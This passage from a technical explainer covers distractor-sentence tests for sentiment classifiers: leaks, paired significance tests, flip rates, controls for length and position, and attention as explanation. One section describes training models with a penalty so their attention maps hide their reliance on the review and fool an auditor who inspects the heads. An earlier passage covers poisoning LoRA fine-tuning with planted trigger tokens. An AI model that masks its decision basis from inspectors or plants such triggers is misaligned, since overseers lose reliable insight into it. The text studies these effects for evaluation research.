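A model trained on full inputs is much less likely to use a weak cue in the distractor, because the review predicts the label far better. It may score 50% on distractor-only inputs even though a leak exists. It may also give the same answer to every distractor-only input, because its training included no such inputs. Its score reveals only the leaks that this model uses when the review is missing.

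Retraining can miss cues too. The embedding model can't find a cue in word order, so a chance score from it is weaker evidence that there is no cue than a chance score from BERT. Retraining also finds a cue only if it is in both the training data and the test data. A tester who has built only a test set, because the model came ready-made, can split that set into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until every part has been scored.

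Neither paper states outright which method it used for SST+Wiki. Pruthi and colleagues do say that for another task, guessing a person's gender from a biography, they retrained models on text without the pronouns. They list those scores in the same way as the SST+Wiki scores. Habacker and colleagues added their removal step to the script that trains BERT.

The instructions that the University of Amsterdam group published with its code also suggest that it retrained its models on the inputs without the review. The example command for BERT trains and evaluates a model in one run. The script for the reimplementation runs seven experiments for each task and seed. Six of these would test the two versions of the attention penalty at three strengths, including zero, which leaves one for the inputs without the review. Both teams almost certainly retrained, which makes their scores near 50% better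 evidence that the dataset has no leak.

### Finding the cause of a score above chance

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least time.

When a test set has unequal numbers of each label, the formula gives the chance level from the label counts in the test set and in the model's answers. If the model's score matches that level, there is no leak. Balanced accuracy gives the same information in one number.

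A tester who trains for ten epochs (passes through the data) and reports the best of the ten test scores can expect a score above 50% even if the model is only guessing. If the ten sets of guesses were unrelated, the best score would average about 51.8% on 1,821 items. Choosing the epoch on validation data avoids this problem, and both teams did so for their main experiments.

**Incomplete removal of the review.** Reading a few dozen distractor-only inputs can reveal whether parts of the reviews remain. Some treebank sentences can mislead a script that looks for the end of the review. One training sentence that Potts prints, from a review labeled negative, begins "Imagine O. Henry 's The Gift of the Magi". A script that deletes everything up to the first full stop would remove only "Imagine O." and leave the rest, including the words "scuzzy underbelly". Keeping the review and the distractor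 in separate fields avoids this error.

A model can still infer the length of a deleted review if the script replaces the review with blanks or mask tokens. It can also do so if the tester fills every input up to a fixed total length, because longer reviews then get shorter distractors. This matters only if positive and negative reviews differ in length. The tester can check by training a very simple classifier on the length of the distractor-only input and the position where the distractor starts. If the classifier scores above chance, the tester can remove the placeholders and use distractors of one length for all reviews.

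**Duplicates across the splits.** If the same review appears with the same distractor in the training and test data, a model can memorise the pair and recall the label from the distractor. Duplicated reviews with different distractors don't raise the distractor-only score, and neither do repeated distractors if they are assigned at random. Potts finds ten duplicates among the 8,544 training sentences (a count that includes the neutral ones), one in the validation data and none in the test data. He counted duplicates within each split, so a tester still has to search for duplicates between splits. But a large effect would take many duplicates. Each memorised pair replaces a guess with a correct answer, which adds half a correct answer on average, so raising the score on SST+Wiki to 52.8% would take about 100 pairs.

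Distractors can become tied to the label by accident. If the file lists all the positive reviews first and the script takes Wikipedia pages in alphabetical order, the first letter of the distractor will predict the label. Shuffling the distractors across all the reviews, rebuilding the data and retraining tests for this. If the score falls to 50%, the original pairing was at fault, and the shuffled data can replace the original. If the score doesn't fall, the cause is most likely in the removal step.

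A score clearly below 50% also points to a leak when the labels are balanced, since reversing every answer would give a score above 50%. This can happen when a dataset uses every distractor twice, once with a positive review and once with a negative one, and the two copies fall on different sides of the train/test split. A model that memorises the training pairs will mislabel every matching copy in the test set. Both copies should go on the same side of the split.

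### How strong and how rare a leak can be

A single token can control a model's answers. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added one date at a random place in every training text of one class but not the other. They then fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. For the test, they put such a date into all 25,000 texts of both classes.

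A model trained without the dates assigned 14,003 test texts to one class and 10,997 to the other. After training with dates in the first class, the model assigned 24,686 texts to that class. After training with dates in the second class instead, it assigned 24,488 texts to the second. The date outweighed the rest of the text, which was still present, in about 98% of cases.

In a distractor-sentence test, this kind of leak would let a model that ignores the reviews score nearly perfectly on full inputs. The model would also score nearly perfectly on the distractors alone, which would reveal the leak to the tester. Wikipedia sentences contain many details that could cause such a leak, since the opening sentence of a biography usually contains a birth date and often a nationality. Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried country names and HTML tags, and placed the tokens at the beginning or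 end of the text, with similar results.

They conclude that larger models are no safer, but their figures are mixed. They measured how much more accurate each model was on test texts with the planted tokens than on clean ones. With heavier planting in movie reviews, the difference was 20 points for a model with 22 million parameters, less than 1 point for one with 8 billion, and 12 points for one with 24 billion. The difference may also be small only because a model was already so accurate on clean reviews that the tokens could add little.

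Rewriting the text does not reliably remove a leak. When Mateos Salles and colleagues had language models paraphrase text containing planted tokens, the share of cases in which those tokens controlled the answer fell from 50.1% to 18.8%. Markup tended to disappear, but dates and country names stayed because they look like part of the content. Reassigning the distractors is a better fix for a leak than rewording them.

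A rare leak is much harder to detect than a common one. If a share c of the items contains a cue that always reveals the label, and the model guesses on the rest, its distractor-only score is 50% plus half of c. A cue in 10% of the items raises the score to 55%. With 1,821 items, a cue in fewer than about 4.6% of them leaves the score within the range expected from guessing. The actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted were in 0.3% of the training reviews, but the model still lost 33 points when the names were misleading. A cue in 0.3% of the distractors would raise the distractor-only score by 0.15 points.

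A chance-level score on the distractor alone rules out any cue common enough to explain high accuracy on full inputs, which is enough for the argument about the review. The distractor could still contain a rarer cue that a model might learn and later follow.

To look for rarer cues, the tester can check each token in the distractors. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest calculating how uncertain the label remains given that the token is present. With balanced labels, this is 1 bit if the token is unrelated to the label and 0 if it occurs with only one label. They left out tokens that occur in fewer than 50 texts, but a cue found in 0.3% of the 6,920 training items of SST+Wiki would occur only about 20 times. Lowering the limit produces false alarms, because a token that occurs ten times has a 1 in 512 chance of occurring with the same label every time, and a large pool has thousands of rare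 tokens. For cues this rare, a script that assigns the distractors at random, with its seed stored, is better evidence than any score.

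## Measuring a drop and finding its cause

A model that scores at chance on the distractors alone may still lose accuracy when a tester adds them to the reviews. To measure the loss, the tester runs the model on every review twice, once without its distractor and once with it, and records the answers as a pair. The tester then uses the pairs to calculate the drop in accuracy and the flip rate, and to run a significance test. These results show how much the answers changed, but finding out why requires running the model on other inputs.

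### Comparing answers review by review

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model classifies 1,821 reviews, the size of the SST+Wiki test set, with these results:

| | Right with the distractor | Wrong with the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 1,620 | 60 |
| Wrong without it | 24 | 117 |

The model gets 1,680 reviews right without distractors (92.3%) and 1,644 with them (90.3%). The drop is 36 reviews, or 2.0 percentage points. The answer changes on 60 + 24 = 84 reviews, so the flip rate is 4.6%.

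Some difference could arise by chance even if the distractors did no harm on balance. In that case, a flip would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the 84 flips should split roughly 42 to 42. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call it the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data. With b for the flips from right to wrong and c for the flips from wrong to right, the statistic is:

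χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 24)² / 84 = 15.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 15.4 or more less than once in 10,000 tests. The formula needs counts, so a tester who enters the shares 3.3% and 1.3% instead will get a result 1,821 times too small.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because both accuracies come from the same reviews. If they came from separate sets of 1,821 reviews, the corresponding statistic would be only about 4.5, because one set might contain harder reviews. The pairs also give a 95% interval for the drop, which extends 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n on either side of the measured drop. In the example, this is 1.0 point, so the drop is probably between 1 and 3 points.

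The formula is unreliable when there are few flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives a workable rule. With 25 or more flips, it corrects the formula slightly by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring, which would give 14.6 here. With fewer than 25, it calculates the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses. If 9 answers go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the uncorrected statistic is 4.5, which looks significant, but the exact probability of a split at least this uneven is 6.5%.

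### Why accuracy hides most of the flips

In the example, 84 answers changed, but the number of correct answers fell by 36. Sixty answers became wrong and 24 became right, so 48 of the changes cancelled out.

This can easily happen in a sentiment test. Suppose the model treats many of the distractors as slightly negative. Adding them will make it mislabel some positive reviews it had gotten right, but also correctly label some negative reviews it had mistaken for positive. If all 84 flips in the example went from "positive" to "negative", accuracy would fall by 6.6 points on the 909 positive reviews and rise by 2.6 points on the 912 negative ones. The overall drop of 2.0 points averages these two changes, so testers should report flips separately for each label.

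Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same kind of cancellation when they compressed language models to make them cheaper to run. Across seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. They traced this to the gap in probability between a model's top two answers. The gap was smaller when the model was wrong, so a slight disturbance changed wrong answers more often than right ones. On a general knowledge test, one 70-billion-parameter model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

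Their questions mostly had several wrong options, so a wrong answer could change and still be wrong. With two sentiment labels, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. In the invented example, the model changes 3.6% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones.

The number of hidden flips is limited because distractors can only correct mistakes the model makes without them. The model in the example makes 141 mistakes without distractors, so at most 141 corrections could cancel out 141 new mistakes, for a total of 282 hidden flips. For a model that is 99% accurate on the same reviews, the limit is 36.

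A tester can also calculate the flip rate without labels. Ribeiro and colleagues tested five sentiment models on unlabelled tweets about airlines, adding random links and user names that should make no difference. Between 7.4% and 24.8% of predictions changed, depending on the model. Without labels, though, a tester can't tell which changes were mistakes.

If a model gives different answers to the same input, the tester should also run the reviews twice without distractors and report how many answers change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares reordering the options in multiple-choice questions with repeating the questions unchanged. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often after reordering. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) likewise subtract the answer changes in a matched control when they measure how models react to a user's disagreement.

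### How many reviews the test needs

Card and colleagues estimate that the 1,821 test reviews of the binary treebank give an 80% chance of a significant result when a new model differs by about 1 point from the best model of May 2020. The detectable difference depends on how often the two models disagree.

The smallest drop that a distractor test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(flip rate / n), where n is the number of reviews. With 1,821 reviews, this is 1.4 points at a flip rate of 4.6% and 2.1 points at 10%. With 36 reviews and a flip rate of 30%, it is about 26 points.

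Pairing each review with several distractors gives more answers but no more reviews, and McNemar's test treats every answer as independent. Khan and T compared the released version of Laya with one they had trained further, using 7,080 pairs of answers from only 177 texts. The further-trained version was 1.9 points more accurate, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.003. But when they resampled the texts, keeping all the answers for each text together, the 95% interval for the difference was −4.4 to +9.1 points, so they treated it as noise. Testers who use several distractors per review should resample in the same way.

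### Five possible causes and their controls

A significant drop shows that the model does worse when the distractor is added, but not that the distractor's content misled it. Adding a sentence also makes the input longer, may shift the review's position or push part of it past the model's input limit, and produces a kind of text that may not appear in the training data.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
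|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Give the model only the part of the review that fits in the full input, without the distractor | The shortened review causes the same drop |
| Added length | Keep length and position fixed and change the content, then vary the length | All texts of one length cost about the same, and longer ones cost more |
| Position | Put the same distractor before the review and after it | The size of the drop depends on the place |
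| Unfamiliar format | Train a copy of the model on reviews with distractors, then test it with distractors from another pool | The drop shrinks |
| Sentiment that the model sees in the distractor | Compare distractors that the model scores as positive and as negative | The answers move towards the distractor's label |

Truncation is the easiest cause to rule out, because the tester can count tokens and calculate the drop only for inputs that fit in the model's window. If many don't fit, the tester can use a larger window or the shortened review from the table to measure how much of the drop comes from the missing text.

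Liu (2026, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*) tested for an effect of length by keeping the amount of added text the same and changing only its content. Five small language models had to find a code number in a long text. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was at least 96% accurate in texts of up to 32,000 tokens when the added text was neutral filler, but only 11% to 21% accurate in texts of 8,000 tokens or more when the added statements had the same form as the one containing the code. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different number for the code the model had to find.

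Testers can use the same design for judging reviews as for finding a number, though the tasks differ. They can add one of three 15-word distractors to a review: random words, an encyclopedic sentence or a repeated neutral phrase. If one lowers accuracy much more than the others, length alone can't explain the drop.

Researchers disagree about what blank space and hidden tokens measure when used as controls for length, though they may seem purer than other controls. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of at least 7.9% with 30,000 added tokens that the models could not attend to, and concludes that length itself hurts performance.

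Liu also found a loss with hidden tokens, but interprets it differently. In the code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap that hidden tokens leave in the position numbers, since such gaps never occurred in the model's training. Blank space also lowered accuracy. On general knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of it reduced one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas the same amount of neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%. Liu has no visible-text comparison for longer inputs on those questions, so length may still matter there. For a sentiment test, ordinary neutral text is the better control because the distractors are also ordinary text.

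In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested six models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the empty phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence lowered accuracy by about 10 to 27 points. "And false is not true" is one word longer but lowered accuracy by another 3 to 10 points, so the word "not" probably had an effect of its own. When "and true is true" was added five times to the first sentence instead, three of the six models did better than with a single copy in the second. A longer addition therefore doesn't necessarily lower accuracy more, although this comparison changes where the words were added as well as how many there were.

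The effect of a distractor's position is simple to test and can be large. Chen and colleagues inserted misleading sentences into passages for a question-answering task. One of their models scored 77.1 without a misleading sentence, 72.1 with one at the end and 40.9 with one at the beginning.

An unfamiliar format is harder to isolate as the cause of a drop. A classifier trained only on single sentences about films might do badly with any second sentence, whether it is about the film or about a lake. Training on reviews with distractors removes the unfamiliarity, but it also gives the model more examples and may teach it to ignore the added text. The comparison model should therefore get the same number of extra examples without distractors. A simpler check is to add a neutral sentence about the film, which looks more like part of a normal review. If the drop is much smaller with that sentence,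 the change of subject or style probably matters.

Random assignment makes it fairly easy to test whether the distractor's sentiment has an effect. The tester has the model label each distractor alone, then sorts the distractors by label. If the two labels are equally common, about half the reviews will have a distractor whose label is the opposite of the review's. Suppose, in the invented example, that 51 of the 60 newly wrong answers come from this half. If the distractor's sentiment had no effect, the number should be closer to 30.

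This comparison should be made separately for positive and negative reviews. If the model labels most distractors negative, most positive reviews will have an opposing distractor. If positive reviews are also easier to disturb for some other reason, pooling the two groups would make that look like an effect of the distractors' sentiment.

### When the added sentence has an opinion

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered accuracy by only a point or two, but adding sentences with the opposite sentiment, like the one about tea in a beer review, lowered it far more. On beer reviews, the accuracy of a BERT model that used the full text fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, below the 68.9% that always giving the more common label would have scored. On hotel reviews, where the labels were equally common, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.3%.

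To do well on this test, a model has to recognise that the opinion in the distractor sentence is not about the beer. The BERT model apparently did this badly. When the distractor sentence was about a carpet instead of tea, its accuracy was 61.6%, barely higher than with tea, even though beer reviews rarely discuss carpets.

Because the added sentence always contradicts the label, a program could score 100% by ignoring the reviews and predicting the opposite of that sentence's sentiment. High accuracy on the full inputs therefore wouldn't prove that a model used the reviews. The opinionated sentences test something useful, but their results should be reported separately from those for neutral distractors.

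Order may also affect which of two opinions a model follows. Khan and T gave Laya 80 pairs of sentiment texts with different labels. When one text came directly after the other, the released version followed the later text in 68% of pairs and the earlier text in 32%. With 100 tokens of neutral text between them, it followed the later text in 46% of pairs and the earlier text in 44%.

Some of Chen and colleagues' models select part of a text, called the rationale, before classifying it. For these models, the researchers also measured the attack capture rate, which is the share of the inserted text that ends up in the rationale, averaged over all inputs. A model that always leaves the inserted sentence out has a rate of zero.

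On a fact-checking task, one of these models was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the evidence and left out the inserted sentence, and 73.6% of the time when it selected the inserted sentence and left out the evidence. Part of this gap may be due to harder inputs in the second group, since the model's own selections determined which inputs fell into each group.

A low capture rate can be misleading when the model selects single words. On hotel reviews, the same type of model had a capture rate of 18.4%, but its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3%. The sentence "My car is filthy." has five tokens including the full stop, so a model that selects only "filthy" captures 20% of it. This model nearly always selected words like "dirty" and "clean" when they described a car, so its low rate probably means that it selected just the adjective. Reporting how often the rationale includes the adjective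 would have shown this more clearly.

### The Laya study

Khan and T's November 2026 study applies several of these controls to Laya. The figures below pool its five tasks unless described as sentiment figures. Khan and T warn against drawing conclusions from ten-point differences on a single task because each task has so few texts.

They compared three versions of the model: the released version, one they trained further on 2,818 short texts, and one they trained further on those texts plus 761 long copies of some of them. They made each long copy by placing a short text at random in 100 to 900 words of office boilerplate. They ran all three versions with windows of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

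With the largest window, nothing was cut in the experiment on kinds of distractor. It also includes the score without any added text, so it gives a true drop. These are the results for the released version, averaged over three positions:

| Added text | Tasks | No added text | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic sentences | Pooled | 79% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
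| Office boilerplate | Pooled | 79% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Texts from the other tasks | Pooled | 79% | 48% | 46% | 42% |
| Neutral texts from the sentiment task | Sentiment only | 100% | 92% | 84% | 88% |

Length can't explain the differences between the kinds of text, because they were compared at the same lengths. At 800 tokens, texts from the other tasks lowered the score by 15 points more than encyclopedic sentences did. The task texts look like the ones Laya is supposed to judge, and some contain complaints or praise, so they aren't proper distractors for a sentiment question. The neutral texts in the last row are also a special case, because "neutral" was one of the possible answers.

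Even the encyclopedic sentences lowered the score by 14 points at 100 tokens, while another 700 tokens lowered it by only 8 more. Most of the drop therefore came with the first few sentences. Khan and T suggest that Laya rates the document as a whole instead of locating the decisive passage, so it treats a document that is mostly boilerplate as unremarkable. They didn't test this explanation.

Accuracy also depended on where the text to be judged appeared. With 800 tokens of office boilerplate, the released version scored 62% when that text came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it was last. It scored 79% on the texts alone, so the drops were 17, 37 and 28 points. In another experiment, the text to be judged came 100 tokens after the start, and lengthening the document after it did not lower accuracy.

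#### The cut at 512 tokens

The sentiment question leaves room for 485 tokens of text. The released version scored 41.7% when the decisive text began at token 400 and fitted entirely, and 19.4% when it began at token 500, past the cutoff. The version trained on long documents scored 66.7% and 30.6% at the same positions. These sentiment figures have wide margins of error, but the pooled results also fell at the cutoff.

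Losing only part of the decisive text can cause errors. With the window at 512, the version trained on long documents scored 76% when all of the decisive text fitted, 48% when 40% of it fitted and 28% when none did. A tester who checks only whether the beginning of each review fits would miss these losses.

Increasing the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens tests whether truncation contributed to the drop. It raised accuracy by 6.2 points for the released version and by 21.6 points for the version trained on long documents. The released version gained little because it did badly on long documents even when the decisive text was in the window.

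Laya's confidence was not a useful sign that decisive text had been cut. Khan and T compared pairs of requests, one missing some of the decisive text and one containing all of it, and counted how often the incomplete request had the lower confidence. A good signal would make this happen in nearly every pair, while 50% means no information. The rate was 50% for the released version, 53% for the version trained on short texts and 55% for the one trained on long documents.

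On sentiment alone, the shares were 49%, 34% and 24%, so the two further-trained versions were usually more confident when the decisive text was missing. Accepting only answers with confidence of at least 0.9 would not have solved the problem. With all tasks combined, the version trained on long documents reached this threshold on 59% of requests with missing text, and 65% of those answers were wrong.

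Laya's software records every time it shortens a text that is too long, even if the decisive part came first and the model read all of it.

#### What training on long documents changed

The version trained on long documents was 27.6 points more accurate than the one trained only on short texts when the decisive text was visible. The difference fell to 0.1 points when that text was cut, as one would expect, since training can't help a model use text it doesn't receive.

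That gain comes from documents padded with office boilerplate, as in training. In the experiment that compared kinds of distractor, the gain was 19.2 points with office boilerplate and 13.2 with encyclopedic sentences, which the model had not seen in training. With texts from the other tasks, accuracy fell by 2.0 points, which is within the noise. On sentiment alone, with neutral texts from the same task, the gain was 18.2 points (95% interval 9.8 to 27.6).

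So the model learned something about neutral filler that carried over to a new kind, but it didn't learn to pick out the decisive text from similar text. The version trained on long documents also had 27% more training examples and a larger training window, and Khan and T did not train a version with the same number of extra short copies. They trained each version only once, so a few points of the gain may be due to chance.

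The improvement also faded in inputs longer than those used in training. With a 2,048-token window, the version trained on long documents averaged 74% when the decisive text began between tokens 100 and 800, but only 53% when it began at token 1,000 or 1,500.

The best remedy without retraining was to split the document into overlapping windows of 312 tokens and take the most confident answer. This raised the released version's accuracy from 28% to 40%, but required 6 to 11 passes through the model per document. Khan and T think it helped because each window contained less distracting text. The confidence scores were largely uninformative, so the improvement probably didn't come from finding the right window.

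### Distractors that always come last

The decisive text was at random positions in the Laya study's long copies, but in SST+Wiki a model could learn to skip whatever comes last. A result from reading comprehension shows that learning to do this can badly distort a measured drop.

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) studied a model that answers questions by picking words from a paragraph. The added sentences resembled the question and contained a wrong answer, so they were much more misleading than a neutral distractor. The scores measure how well the model's chosen words overlap with the correct answer, and a perfect match scores 100. For each question, the researchers tried several added sentences and counted the worst result.

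They trained one version of the model on data in which 20% of the examples had a misleading sentence, always at the end of the paragraph. It scored 83.8 on ordinary paragraphs and 79.6 with a misleading sentence at the end, a loss of about 4 points. When they moved the sentence to the front, the score was 52.0, about 32 points lower than on ordinary paragraphs.

This happens because the last sentence of these training paragraphs was always the misleading one, so the model could reliably ignore it without comparing its content with the question. At test time, this strategy doesn't help when the misleading sentence comes first, and it may cause the model to skip a real answer at the end.

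Wang and Bansal then trained versions that differed only in where the added sentence went:

| Place of the added sentence in training | Score with it at the end | Score with it at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| Always last | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Always in the middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

With random placement, scores were about 3 points below the best for each position, but almost equal for both. Random placement barely changes how likely the correct answer is to be in each part of the paragraph, so the model can no longer use position to decide which sentence to ignore.

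For a one-sentence review, random placement means putting the distractor before the review in half the training examples and after it in the other half. In a longer review, the distractor can also go between two sentences. Its placement should not depend on the label, or the model could use position to predict the label.

A model trained this way can still recognise distractors by their style. If every distractor in training is the opening sentence of a Wikipedia page, the model can identify them from birth dates and phrases like "is a town in" alone. Wang and Bansal found a small effect of this kind with the wrong answers they used. A version trained on a fixed set scored 77.4 when tested with the same set and 73.7 with another, while the version trained on varied wrong answers scored about 77 on both. The corresponding check for a model trained on SST+Wiki is to put the Wikipedia sentence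 first, then repeat the test with distractors from a different pool.

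## Using the test to check explanations of a model's decisions

To investigate why a classifier labelled a review negative, one can use an explanation method, which scores each token by its importance to the label. These scores are hard to check because nobody knows the correct ones. A distractor-sentence test can partly check them, because if it shows that a model depends on the review, any explanation that gives the review no importance is wrong. Pruthi and colleagues used SST+Wiki to check attention weights this way.

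### How attention weights work

The simplest of the three models, the embedding model, stores a vector of 128 numbers for each word. It scores each word by taking the dot product of its vector with a "query" vector learned in training. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, and a final layer uses the weighted sum of the word vectors to compute the probability of each label.

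Attention mass is the total attention weight on a chosen set of tokens. The invented input about stale jokes and Lake Vättern has 20 tokens, 11 of them in the review. If every token had a weight of 0.05, the review's attention mass would be 0.55. If "stale" and "cheat" had weights of 0.3 each and the other 18 tokens shared the remaining 0.4 equally, the review's mass would be 0.8.

A review that receives 80% of the attention weight may not account for 80% of the decision, because each weight multiplies a vector, and vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

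Larger models mix information between neighbouring words before they compute the weights, so the vector at "lake" may already contain something about "stale". A high weight on "lake" could then carry the reviewer's opinion into the model's decision.

### The penalty on attention

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Pruthi and colleagues added this penalty to the loss:

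R = −λ log(1 − attention mass on the review)

The logarithm is natural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 1, the penalty is −log(0.04), or about 3.2, for an attention mass of 0.96. It is 0.69 for a mass of 0.5 and only 0.01 for a mass of 0.01. A model that always gives each label a probability of 50% has an ordinary loss of 0.69. Reducing the attention mass on the review from 0.5 to 0 therefore lowers the total loss as much as going from guessing to perfect classification. The researchers trained models with λ at 0 (ordinary training), 0.1 and 1.

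BERT needs a small change to the formula because each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. One version averages the penalty over the heads, while the other uses only the head with the most attention on the review. If one head put 0.96 of its attention on the review and the other eleven put none, the penalty would be 0.27 in the average version and 3.2 in the maximum version. The maximum version is meant to fool an auditor who inspects the heads one at a time.

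After training, the researchers looked for versions of the model whose validation accuracy was within 2% of the original's and kept the one with the least attention on the review.

### Results on SST+Wiki

The table gives accuracy on full inputs and the review's attention mass, both in percent. The 2021 figures come from the original code and are means over five random seeds.

| Model | λ | Accuracy, Pruthi and colleagues | Mass | Accuracy, Habacker and colleagues | Mass |
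|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 68.1 | 49.9 |
| Embedding | 0.1 | 67.9 | 36.4 | 69.5 | 16.9 |
| Embedding | 1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 51.8 | 12.9 |
| BiLSTM | 0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 81.5 |
| BiLSTM | 0.1 | 60.6 | 0.04 | 65.1 | 0.99 |
| BiLSTM | 1 | 61.0 | 0.07 | 64.9 | 0.035 |
| BERT, average | 0 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 91.8 | 17.4 |
| BERT, average | 0.1 | 90.9 | under 0.01 | 91.5 | 0.04 |
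| BERT, average | 1 | 90.6 | under 0.001 | 91.9 | 0.005 |
| BERT, maximum | 0 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 67.4 |
| BERT, maximum | 0.1 | 90.7 | under 0.01 | 91.9 | 0.04 |
| BERT, maximum | 1 | 90.2 | under 0.001 | 91.8 | 0.003 |

In the 2020 results, BERT still scores between 90.2% and 90.9% with the penalty, so it uses the review even though almost none of the measured attention is on it.

The BiLSTM falls from 76.9% to about 61%, which is still far above the range expected from guessing, so this model also uses the review even though less than 0.1% of its attention is on it. Only the embedding model falls to chance, and only at λ = 1.

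### How the review's information gets through

In the embedding model, words don't interact before the weighted sum. A review word can influence the answer only through its own weight and its own vector, so a model that puts little attention on the review has to make the review's vectors longer to use the review. Pruthi and colleagues saw this in another task, guessing a person's gender from a biography, where the penalty applied to the pronouns. The pronouns' vectors grew considerably longer during training, and the embedding model's accuracy stayed above 99%.

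Accuracy is harder to preserve this way on sentiment. For pronouns, the model needs longer vectors for only a few words, but reviews express opinions with thousands of different words, many of them rare in the training data. A word's attention score also depends only on the word, not on its position, so "the" gets the same score in the review and in the Wikipedia sentence. To move attention off the reviews, training has to lower the scores of words typical of reviews, which are the words the model needs.

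The size of the penalty helps explain why accuracy collapses at λ = 1 but not at 0.1. At λ = 1, the embedding model's ordinary attention mass of 48.4% adds 0.66 to the loss. Even if the model classified every review perfectly, its total loss would be almost as high as the 0.69 of a model that ignores the reviews and guesses. At λ = 0.1, the same mass adds only 0.07.

The BiLSTM passes information from word to word before it computes attention, so the vectors at the Wikipedia words can carry the sentiment of the review that came before them. To test for this in the gender task, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM still got over 99% right, while the embedding model fell to about 50%. They report no such test for SST+Wiki, where the BiLSTM probably loses accuracy because it has to carry an opinion spread over a sentence instead of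 a single pronoun.

In BERT, too, the review's tokens and the Wikipedia sentence's tokens could otherwise pick up information from each other, so the researchers blocked attention between them in every layer. BERT places a marker at the start of each input and classifies the text from the marker's final vector. The marker could attend to both sentences, but no other token could attend to the marker.

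The penalty applied only to the marker's attention in the last of the 12 layers. Habacker and colleagues first thought the 2020 paper meant all layers, but its authors corrected them by email. The marker can collect the review's sentiment in the first 11 layers without penalty. In the last layer, it only has to keep that information, for example by attending to itself.

BERT's result therefore shows only that a model can rely heavily on the review while giving it little attention in the last layer, the layer people often show in attention maps. An auditor who also inspected the earlier layers might have found plenty of attention on the review, but neither team reports those weights. Applying the penalty in every layer would be a much harder test, because the model would have almost no way to use the review except through longer vectors.

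### Attention in models without the penalty

One objection to the experiment is that ordinary developers don't train their models to hide anything. The results for λ = 0 weaken this objection. Evenly spread attention would give the review about 45.5% of the mass, its share of the tokens. The embedding model gives it 48.4%, although only the review contains information about the label. A reader of these weights would think that the two sentences matter about equally.

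BERT's ordinary attention is unstable. The attention mass on the review, averaged over the heads, was 59.0% in the original experiment, 17.4% when Habacker and colleagues reran the same code, and 68.7% with their own version of BERT. Accuracy was between 90.8% and 91.8% in all three cases. They suggest that attention mass may be sensitive to randomness in training. If so, a value of 17.4% is weak evidence of how much a model depends on the review.

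More attention doesn't guarantee more influence either. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made small language models give more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but retrieval of information from the text did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and may have worsened in a 3-billion-parameter version. This is weaker evidence than SST+Wiki because the researchers confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back but measured its effects at distances of 40 to 90.

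People can still find altered attention weights convincing. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students short biographies and the occupation a BiLSTM had predicted for each, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They rated the highlights' trustworthiness 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the penalised one. Both models were about 3 points more accurate than one trained without gender words, so the students must have been wrong about some of the penalised model's predictions, though the figures don't show how many. Habacker and colleagues did not repeat the study because they considered three participants too few.

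### The reproduction and the dispute over the weaker models

With the original code, Habacker and colleagues confirmed the main result for BERT. In their own version, accuracy fell more. At λ = 1, it dropped from 91.2% to 85.4% with the average penalty and from 91.1% to 86.0% with the maximum penalty. These are losses of 5.8 and 5.1 points, although their text mentions 4 and 6 percent. The rule of choosing a model version within 2% of the original accuracy should have prevented such losses, and they don't explain why it didn't.

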